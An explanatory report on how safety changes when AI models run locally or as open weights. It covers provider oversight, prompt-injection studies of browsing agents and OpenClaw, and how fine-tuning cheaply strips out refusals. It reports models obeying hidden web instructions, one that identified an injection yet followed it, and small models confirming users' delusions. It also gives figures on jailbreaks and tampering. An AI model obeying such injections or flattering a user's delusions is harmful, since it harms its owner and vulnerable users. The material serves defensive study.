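# Keeping AI Assistants Safe When They Run Locally, Without Provider Oversight

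## What changes when a model runs on the user's own machine

An AI assistant is a program built around a language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text how to carry on a conversation. Most people use one over the internet. They type a question into a website or app, and a company's servers run the model and send back the answer. A model run this way is called a hosted model, and the company that runs it is the provider. The same kind of model can also run on hardware that the user or the user's organization controls, such as a phone, a laptop or a private server. It is then called a local model.

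Running a model on the user's own machine affects safety because nearly all of a provider's safety work depends on requests passing through its machines. When a provider hosts the model, it checks who is asking, filters requests and answers, looks for misuse across millions of conversations, closes accounts and repairs faults.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file. The smaller has 20.9 billion and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI shrank the files by quantization, which means storing weights with fewer bits, about four each for most of the weights in these models. Anyone who has such a file can run, copy and change the model. A model is called open-weight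 when anyone may download its file.

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text and picks up most of its knowledge. For gpt-oss, that text amounted to trillions of word fragments. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. This learned tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and the file contains no separate list of forbidden topics or switch that controls it.

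Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might use it to teach a model the firm's drafting style. Because fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, as the developer did to teach the model to refuse, it can also undo that teaching.

### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks an assistant for an email that will trick a bank's customers into giving away their passwords.

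On a hosted service, each request comes through an account, which gives the provider some information about the user. OpenAI has programs that reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology abilities of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted defenders. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a later model, GPT-6 Astra, can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as possibly high-risk.

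A filter then checks the request. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the tools: classifiers (models that sort content into acceptable and suspect), larger reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. If the request passes, the model may refuse it. If the model complies, a second filter can block the answer before it reaches the user. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering inputs and outputs as common practice.

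The exchange also leaves a record, which the provider can examine later. A risk report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists this offline monitoring separately from the company's real-time classifiers. Later review matters because one fraudulent email could pass for a training exercise for bank staff, but forty from one account, each for a different bank, could not. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) makes the same point about violence, saying that a worrying pattern may only show across several conversations. When OpenAI's systems flag an account, trained reviewers read the material in context. They may close the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to block new ones. If they see an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

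Providers routinely cut off people's access. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. For the previous six months, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans and 52,000 appeals, of which 1,700 succeeded. These totals are a poor measure of dangerous use because they also cover breaches such as using the service from an unsupported region, and because a banned person may return under another name.

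The provider's last step is to fix the problems it finds. Anthropic's investigators turn what they learn from each case into better classifiers, policies and product safeguards, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*. OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), fixes them and tests again. Each fix reaches every user because they all use the provider's copy of the model.

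Protections for hosted models have gaps too. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. But the gap was in Anthropic's own systems, so the company could find and fix it.

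When the same request goes to a model on a laptop, a chat program loads the weights into memory, passes them the text and displays the output. There is no account, and any log is stored on the owner's own disk. There is also no filter unless the program came with one, such as a guard model (a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests or answers), and the owner can switch that off. The model may still refuse, but the owner can reword the request two hundred times in an evening without anyone noticing, fine-tune the model to stop refusing, or download a copy from someone who has already done so.

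When a model runs on the user's own machine, the provider can no longer monitor activity across users, cut someone off, fix problems quickly, or apply filters that the user cannot remove. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a 2025 paper on open-weight models, sorts safeguards by how much control the developer needs over the place where the model runs. It rules out access controls for open weights because everyone already has access.

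The easiest change to underrate is that the provider can no longer fix the copies people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases, the hosted GPT-4o and the downloadable gpt-oss-120b. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better one and asked people to switch, but every existing copy would have kept working as before.

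### Who is in charge of the model

"Local" covers quite different situations, and much confusion about local safety comes from running them together.

A managed on-device model is one that the maker of the device, operating system or app ships and updates. Users ordinarily can't open the model file, and the maker can replace it quickly. A self-hosted model is one whose weights the user has downloaded and can change freely. In a third setting, a business or app developer runs a downloaded model for other people, as when a hospital runs one for its doctors or a start-up for its customers. The service looks hosted to those people, but the company that trained the model has no more control over it than over any other download. OpenAI warns developers in this position that they may have to add their own safeguards to match those built into its hosted products.

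| Setting | Who can change the weights or remove filters | Who can notice misuse across users | Who can repair or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | The provider | The provider, for everyone at once |
| Managed on-device model | The maker, unless someone breaks the lock | Usually nobody, if requests stay on the device | The maker, through updates |
| Self-hosted model | The owner | Nobody | The owner, one copy at a time |
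| Model that a business runs for others | The business | The business, if it looks | The business, for its own users |

A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, and local if it runs on the user's own machine. Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. For example, a table of models published in May 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes several open-weight Chinese models that the group accessed through the cloud companies Fireworks and Together. Such companies can filter content and ban users much as OpenAI does, but a customer who dislikes the filters can use the same model elsewhere. A model can also be local without being open-weight. Apple has shipped a small language model inside iPhones since 2024 without offering the weights for download.

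### Five people to keep in mind

Whether a given protection works depends on whom it has to work against, or for.

The first is the owner who wants to do harm. This person has the weights, time and a motive, and will remove any safeguards that can be removed. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this take a lot of resources.

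Owners who mean no harm can also weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it carelessly, since even harmless training data can have this effect. For example, a shop might train a model on its old customer emails and put the result on its website. The shop will probably never test whether the model's refusals have weakened.

Other users have a modified copy without knowing it. A modified model is a redistributed version whose refusals someone has weakened or removed. Many are labeled "uncensored", but the label can get lost when people share the files again. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, and that any one contributor can introduce harmful behavior, including a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior activated by a particular trigger.

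The fourth is an outsider who attacks an innocent owner's assistant. If an assistant can read and send email, a stranger can send a message containing instructions for it to follow. This attack, called prompt injection, also threatens hosted assistants, but their provider can see it spreading and respond. Models differ in how well they resist. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, may withstand such hijacking better than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated.

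The last concern is a vulnerable user whom nobody is watching over, such as a teenager in distress who talks to a local model on a laptop at night. ChatGPT shows such users crisis services in their area, and if a parent has linked accounts, OpenAI may alert the parent after its systems and human reviewers find signs of acute distress. A local model can still suggest a helpline if its safety training remains intact, but no reviewer is there to alert anyone.

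Of these five people, only the first wants the safeguards gone, so the complaint that local safeguards are "trivial to remove" is true but decisive only in that case. A filter that its owner can delete in a minute is useless against an owner who wants to do harm. It may still be quite good at protecting an owner whose inbox a stranger is attacking, because that owner has every reason to leave it on.

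### Why people run models locally

The most common reason to run a model locally is privacy, since the monitoring described above that lets a provider spot a fraudster also lets it read a patient's notes. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on getting reliable answers from small local models, lists the legal constraints. European law restricts the transfer of health data outside the EU, and American legal-ethics guidance says that a client's confidences may not go into a self-learning AI tool without the client's informed consent. A contract with a provider can solve part of this, but it requires legal review, an IT team and a budget, which a small rural hospital may not have.

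A local model costs nothing per token beyond hardware and electricity, while Alkiek and colleagues put the price of a leading hosted model at $50 per million output tokens (word fragments) in September 2026. A local model also works without an internet connection. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone.

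The remaining reason is control, and the same publication has a good example. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds its own speech models for te reo Māori, under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Control also means that no company can retire the model, raise its price or change how it behaves. Owners often choose a local model because nobody can recall it.

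### How far behind local models are

The usual drawback is ability. How large it is depends on which models one compares.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models, wherever they run, trail closed ones. For each major open release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon Ergo, the leading American one, was 175 days behind on December 1. He notes that closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

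Other estimates are mostly in the same range. Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, up from about three in October 2025, so the gap has not been closing steadily. On cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a lag of four to seven months for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

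The shorter figures are somewhat suspect because developers can tune a model, on purpose or not, toward tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private tests across 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than two to ten months, depending on the task.

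Most of these leading open models will not fit on a laptop. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026). Even at four bits each, they would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Alkiek and colleagues write that a laptop or phone currently runs models of a few billion weights, and that these fail mainly on questions that need specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning. The four-billion-weight model they tested answered 79% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, taking about ten seconds each. When it reasoned first, it answered 86% correctly but took 81 seconds a question on a data-center chip.

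Expensive personal machines can run much more capable models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier, though it warned that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The best model's score on one widely used index rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same.

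Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, dangerous capabilities reach users' own machines later. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with monitoring on all its tool use. If the lag on cybersecurity stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear around March or April 2027, and whoever downloaded it would decide whether to monitor it.

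## Which protections have to be inside the model

When a chat app handles a dangerous question well, the user cannot tell how much is due to the model's weights and how much to the software around them. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions about suicide. They asked each question 100 times through the ordinary app and 100 times through the API, the direct connection programmers use, with no added instructions or safety layers. Clinicians had already rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. On the riskiest questions, the models answered directly 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% of the time through the API. On questions one risk level lower, they did so 48.4% of the time in the apps and 80.1% through the API.

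Testing a model over a direct connection reasonably approximates running it locally, because it leaves out most of what a provider adds. One of the five models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, has open weights. Over a direct connection, it never answered five of the six riskiest questions, but it answered the sixth every time. In Meta's app, it answered the sixth once in 100 tries. The weights therefore held the protection against the first five questions, while the app provided almost all of the protection against the sixth. The app's effect varies by model, and Google's Gemini was slightly more forthcoming in its app than over a direct connection.

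### Six protections and who wants them

Whether a protection has to be in the weights depends on who might want to remove it and whether other software could do the same job.

Refusing dangerous requests mainly protects people other than the owner, such as the bank customers in the phishing example. An owner who wants to do harm will want to remove the refusals, and so will some harmless owners, such as a crime novelist whose requests the model keeps refusing. A separate filter can block the same requests, but the owner can switch it off.

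Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model also protects other people. If a model never learned how to make a particular weapon, rewording the request will not reveal the method. A hostile owner would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. A filter outside the model cannot provide this protection because it leaves the knowledge in the model file. According to Casper and colleagues, current work suggests that removing whole scientific fields from the training data gives lasting protection, while filtering the data to shape simple tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, does not.

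Prompt injection threatens the owner, so the owner has no reason to remove the model's resistance to it. Other software can screen incoming text or limit what the assistant may do afterwards, but the model still has to read that text to be useful, and the attack happens while it reads.

A good response in a crisis protects the user, who may be the owner's child or customer, and few owners would object to it. A separate program can display a helpline number when it detects certain words, but the model has to handle the rest of the conversation.

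An assistant that admits uncertainty protects the people who rely on its answers. Owners want this as long as the assistant doesn't hedge everything, and software can provide much of this protection by measuring the model's confidence.

The last protection is limits on what the assistant can do when it works as an agent, taking actions such as sending emails or deleting files. These limits protect the owner and anyone else the actions affect, although an owner may loosen them for convenience. Separate software can enforce most of them better than the model's weights can. If the operating system denies the assistant access to a folder, the assistant cannot read or change the files in it, whatever the model outputs. The model's own judgment matters when the owner has allowed a type of action in general, such as sending email, and the assistant must decide whether to send a particular message.

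| Protection | Whom it mainly protects | Would the owner want it gone? | Can separate software do the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | Other people | Yes, if the owner wants to do harm; sometimes otherwise | Partly, until the owner switches it off |
| Lacking dangerous knowledge | Other people | Only if the owner wants that knowledge | No |
| Resisting prompt injection | The owner | No | Partly |
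| Responding well in a crisis | The user | Rarely | Only small parts, such as showing a helpline |
| Admitting uncertainty | Whoever relies on the answer | No, unless the model hedges too much | Largely, if it can read the model's internal activity |
| Staying within limits as an agent | The owner and anyone affected | Rarely, but the owner may loosen it | Mostly, through permissions |

As the table suggests, trained-in refusals are weakest against an owner who wants to do harm. Knowledge missing from the model is a partial exception, because a hostile owner has to add it and may not have it. When the owner and the designer want the same thing, the protection stays in place, but it may still work badly. The table therefore overstates how well trained-in protections work in that case. For example, small models sometimes obey instructions on a stranger's web page, though nobody who runs a local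 assistant wants them to.

### What no set of weights can do

A model's weights don't change between conversations, so it can draw on an earlier session only if a program saved information from it and added that to the prompt. Forty requests for phishing emails would expose a fraudster to a provider, but a local model handles each one as an unrelated request. A history kept by the chat program would cover only one machine.

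A locally run model can't verify a user's identity on its own. If someone claims to be a hospital pharmacist, the model can assess whether the claim is plausible, but it has no account history to check it against. It also can't detect that five hundred other people received the same suspicious attachment that morning.

Software around a local model fills some of these gaps. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to accept each request to a small model, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to answer it, and whether to release the answer. The checks depend on each other. When the researchers withheld the evidence from the final check, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. But the system keeps no memory between requests, and whoever installs it sets the rules.

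### What filters and bans are worth

An illustrative calculation shows how much the missing layers matter. Suppose a model's refusals stop 90% of harmful requests, and a provider's filter stops 95% of the rest. When the model runs locally, without the filter, 10% of harmful requests succeed. On the hosted service, only 5% of that 10% succeed, or 0.5% of the total.

People who want something badly will try more than once. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

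| Number of tries | Hosted, with filter | Local |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 20 | about 10% | 88% |
| 200 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row shows that a filter mostly delays misuse. Given 200 tries, someone would probably get through the hosted service as well, so the provider also has to cut that person off. If it closes an account after three blocked requests, each account has about a 1.5% chance of success, and making 20 tries takes seven accounts. On a laptop, no provider counts the blocked requests, so the person can keep trying.

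Real tries are not independent, and assuming they are can cause an error in either direction. Repeating the same words may gain nothing. When Cantor and colleagues tested Llama 4 Scout without its app, it gave a direct answer to each of the 30 questions either all 100 times or never. An attacker facing such a model has to change the wording.

A success rate measured on single tries is a poor guide to how often an attacker can succeed by rewording an instruction after each failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested hidden instructions against seven web-browsing agents, with an attacker who could revise each instruction and had up to 64 tries. The original instructions worked on GPT-5.5 in 0.49% of tasks. If the tries had been independent, the attacker would have succeeded in about 27% of tasks within 64 tries, but the actual figure was 65%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the first-try rate was 2.05% and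 the same calculation gives 73%, but the attacker succeeded in only 31% of tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the filter stops 95% of the requests that get past the refusals. A provider that measured its filter on ordinary harmful requests would probably overestimate this figure, because a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the filter. Weaknesses overlapped in *BrowseSafe++*, where attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the 1,024 tasks. That is about nine in ten of the tasks on which attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent. If the filter caught only 60% of what the refusals missed, 4% of harmful requests would get through, and the chance of at least one success in 20 tries would be 56%.

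Even the local column overstates the protection against an owner who wants to do harm. That owner can retrain the model to stop refusing, and then their first harmful request will work.

### Instructions hidden in documents and web pages

Web pages already contain instructions aimed at AI models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, plus two databases of internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,400 such instructions. About 87% of them were invisible to human readers. Many are crude attempts to annoy or detect bots, such as an order to return random numbers, but about 1,500 are meant to manipulate someone's reputation.

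The researchers then had 13 models summarize pages containing 100 of these instructions, in four formats. Small open models followed the hidden instruction in 4.2% of runs, compared with 0.6% for medium-sized open models and for closed ones. The small models also pointed out the instruction less often, in 4.8% of runs compared with 25.1% for closed models. In six runs, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway.

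Format made a large difference. Small models given only a page's plain text obeyed hidden instructions 8.0% of the time, since plain text lacks the markup that shows a passage was hidden. Keeping the markup makes a page much longer, and small models often failed because the page did not fit. Their owners therefore have to choose between removing the markup and risking that failure. Each run involved a single summary, so the results don't show whether an assistant with tools would have gone on to do damage.

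*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested models with 94 prompts from Reddit, GitHub, public datasets and research papers, and very small models did far worse than larger ones. The prompts worked 71.3% of the time on Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights and 62.8% of the time on Gemma 3 with one billion. They worked 34.0% and 30.9% of the time on two other models of about that size, and never on six models with three to seven billion weights. Resisting every well-known prompt in a test is weak evidence of safety, because developers can train against such prompts. GPT-5.5 also looked nearly immune until the attacker began to adapt.

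The risks are greater when the assistant can act. OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own machines, takes in messages from several channels while it has access to files, the command line and websites where the owner is logged in (*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, 2026). Someone who asks it to summarize the day's Slack messages may also expose it to an instruction that a stranger posted there. An audit cited in the same paper put OpenClaw's robustness to prompt injection at 57%. *LivePI* (2026) tested OpenClaw with working email, local files and a wallet holding a limited amount of cryptocurrency, and found that instructions planted in group chats succeeded most often. Stronger models do not remove the problem. In *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6% of attack runs succeeded on average across a range of model families.

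Attackers seem to find it easier to change what a model says than what it does. In *BrowseSafe++*, the adapting attacker changed what Sonnet 5 told the user in 40.6% of the relevant tasks, but got it to change something in an application in only 7.9%. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%. These are capable hosted models, and a small local one would probably do worse. Even 7.9% is a lot if the action is a bank transfer, so the owner should limit such actions in software, where the limit still applies if an attacker persuades the model.

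### Users in crisis

Judd, Vaz and Paeth (2025) warn that a chatbot that withdraws when a user mentions suicide may leave that person feeling abandoned and less willing to seek help. Their paper, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, is a clinical evaluation of one open model.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether models' replies contain what a good reply should. Clinicians wrote 718 conversations and a checklist for each, with items such as recognizing the crisis, calming the person down and pointing to suitable help. The median score among 25 models was 71.4% of the weighted criteria. Two open-weight models did worse: gpt-oss-120b met 63.7%, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%, mostly because it often missed that the user was in crisis. But open-weight Kimi K3 beat the median with 73.4%,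 and Muse Glimmer 30B, a fairly small model by current standards, came third with 80.6%. Poor crisis support is therefore a fault of particular models, not a consequence of being open or small. Reply length explains some of the spread, since longer replies tend to meet more criteria and Maverick's were the shortest.

The same tests show that a filter can do this job badly. Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in 7.5% of attempts, which Rein and colleagues traced to a filter somewhere between the model and their software. Blanks were most common when the user was becoming more agitated, at 34.2%, and rare when the user spoke of suicidal thoughts, at 0.8%. The model's score rose from 69.4% to 75.3% when only the conversations it answered were counted.

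Small local models have a more specific weakness, which is that they often confirm a user's delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16-turn conversations with people whose distress grew until they spoke of harming themselves or others. Each conversation was run in two versions, with and without the person also holding a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was a god. Three models small enough for a good laptop, with 7, 8 and 30 billion weights, confirmed the delusion in 53–61% of turns, compared with under 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Without the delusion, every model stayed below 6%.

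All the models noticed distress about equally well with or without a delusion present, but they were much less likely to steer the person toward help when there was one. The researchers tried to fix this with instructions, which any owner could add. Telling the model to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce its agreement with delusions. It agreed less when told to check for a delusion and then write itself advice on how to respond, but the models most prone to agreeing with delusions were unreliable at detecting them. These instructions therefore still depend on judgment that has to come from the model's weights.

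Other studies have mixed results. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), open-weight Llama 4 Scout gave more inappropriate replies than two small OpenAI models, but the hosted Grok 4 Fast was the worst of all. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues tested GPT-5 and three open-weight models on 2,160 scenarios built from 18 real cases. An AI judge rated 37% of the replies as making matters worse, but this figure is only a rough indication because it pools all four models and the judge saw each reply without the earlier conversation.

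### Knowing when not to answer

Small models contain less knowledge, so detecting when they are likely to be wrong matters more. HARISSA, a system Alkiek and colleagues built for local models, does this by reading the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. The owner of a local model can read these numbers, but a customer of a hosted service usually can't.

To set it up, the researchers first have the model answer a large set of questions with known answers, about 10,000 for each medical test, and a program records which answers were right. They then fine-tune the model slightly so that its hidden states reflect whether it is right. Finally, they fit two probes, simple formulas that turn a hidden state into a probability of being correct. One uses the hidden state after the model has read the question, and the other uses the state after it has finished its answer.

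On a single device, the model answers directly and the second probe scores the result. If the score is high enough, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the model reasons at length and answers again, and if the new score is also too low, the question goes to a person. The first probe could have let the model skip the direct answer on hard questions, but it was too weak to be worth using here. Given one right and one wrong answer to medical licensing questions, the second probe scores the right one higher 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the first.

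The four-billion-weight model described earlier then got 85.7% of those licensing questions right in an average of 33 seconds, nearly as many as when it always reasoned first, and in less than half the time. Those figures cover every question. When the system could also hand questions to a person, it delivered fewer wrong answers:

| Test | Questions handed to a person | Wrong answers delivered without handing over | Wrong answers delivered with it |
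|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 8.7% | 14.3% | 9.7% |
| Medical entrance exams | 23.7% | 31.5% | 17.4% |
| General reasoning | 4.2% | 11.3% | 7.4% |

The percentages are shares of all questions, so they also show how many correct answers the system withheld. More than nine in ten withheld answers were wrong on the reasoning test, but only about half were wrong on the licensing questions, where the system withheld nearly as many correct answers as wrong ones.

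All three tests are multiple choice, but a patient who describes a strange pain in their own words gives the system no list of options. Alkiek and colleagues also cite earlier work in which probes of this kind transferred poorly from one set of questions to another. The system would probably be slower on a phone than in these tests. Handing a question over also requires someone to take it, such as a doctor in a hospital, and a person using the model alone at home may have nobody.

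## How retraining weakens refusals

A model picks up most of its knowledge before it learns to refuse, and Casper and colleagues describe that knowledge as hard to remove afterwards. To teach refusal, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Usually the developer then has the model write its own replies and rewards the better ones. This training could in principle erase the dangerous knowledge, but it mostly changes whether the model starts to answer.

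### The first few words

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. A reply that opens with "I cannot" nearly always continues as a refusal, because ordinary sentences that start that way do too. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training relies on this pattern as a shortcut, changing the model's choice of words mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. They called this shallow safety alignment.

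Their evidence came from 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with seven billion weights, began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of this model from before any safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made each of its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%, so the opening words alone were enough to make the model look almost safe.

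In the reverse test, the safety-trained model started from the opening of a harmful answer. It produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given five tokens of that answer, and 57.0% of the time when given forty.

A short formula shows why this matters:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose the two factors start at 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a 63% chance of a harmful answer. Training that cuts the first factor to 0.01 brings the chance below 1% without changing the second. The model then passes a safety test, but anything that returns the first factor to 0.7 also restores the 63% chance of a harmful answer.

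Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the training examples. People who write model replies don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then break off to refuse, so the model isn't trained to stop partway through a harmful answer. Once it refuses from the first word, there are no later mistakes for training to correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically, showing that the training signal stays concentrated on early positions and that the model's later predictions remain close to those of the original.

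### What later work has changed in this account

Shallowness depends partly on how the developer trains the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reordered the training material and found that the model suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens as it did after standard training.

A model's ability to recognize harm extends further into an answer than its tendency to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harmfulness grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, although the model keeps writing. These signs are clearest when the researchers interrupt the answer by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

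Models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests also survives fine-tuning. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes like HARISSA's to tell the two kinds of request apart in eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data. At the last token of the request, the probes worked about as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last position before the reply, versions with clearly weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others.

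So the weakened models still distinguished a bank robbery from a bank loan but no longer acted on the distinction. The result was somewhat less clear on requests from sources not used to train the probes, where the weakened versions kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request. A probe shows only that information is present, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change before the first word causes the loss of refusals.

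Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a causal claim in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They copied internal activity from a safe model into its weakened version, just before the first word of the reply. Copying the final layer's activity restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer feeds almost directly into the choice of word and copying it would restore nearly any behavior. They also found that starting the weakened model's replies with "I'm sorry" sharply reduced harmful answers, but this also works on models with no safety training. Their best evidence is that retraining on as few as ten examples of refusals can repair the damage.

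### Removing refusals on purpose

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which harmless fine-tuning erodes a model's safeguards.

Malicious fine-tuning was already cheap in 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made the model responsive to nearly any harmful instruction. With 100 examples, the share of test requests whose responses received the most harmful rating rose from 1.8% to 91.8%.

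*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes other early cases. One group removed a model's safeguards with 100 examples while preserving its other abilities, and another needed 340 examples to remove GPT-4's. A third retrained downloadable models, including a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, and reduced their refusal rate for unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%.

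Shallow alignment helps explain why retraining weakens refusals so quickly. When Qi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. The model's word choices shifted most in the first few tokens. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found the same shift in five models, whose probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

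Besides fine-tuning, Hossain and colleagues describe methods that directly suppress the internal activity behind refusals. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model for its customers can at least inspect their training data and test the result before they use it, but nobody does this for downloaded weights.

### Why modest hardware is enough

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, which takes far more memory than running it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers. LoRA freezes each table, *W*, and learns a small correction to it, written as the product of two thin tables:

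*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The shared dimension, 16, is the rank, and a low rank means the correction needs few numbers.

Cao and colleagues applied corrections of this rank only to the tables in each model's attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained about 13.6 million numbers, equal to 0.17% of the eight billion they left frozen.

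A common training setup needs about 16 bytes of memory for each number it adjusts, so adjusting all eight billion weights would take around 128 GB, more than one 80 GB data-center chip holds. The LoRA numbers need about 0.2 GB. The frozen model adds roughly 4 GB if the owner loads it at four bits per weight, as Fraser and colleagues did with their smaller models. Even with working memory added, a good gaming card can handle the job. The lower memory requirement helps fraudsters as well as legitimate users, such as a law firm that wants a model to write in its own drafting style.

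### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can weaken its refusals. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of test requests that drew responses with the most harmful rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. More aggressive training settings weakened refusals further.

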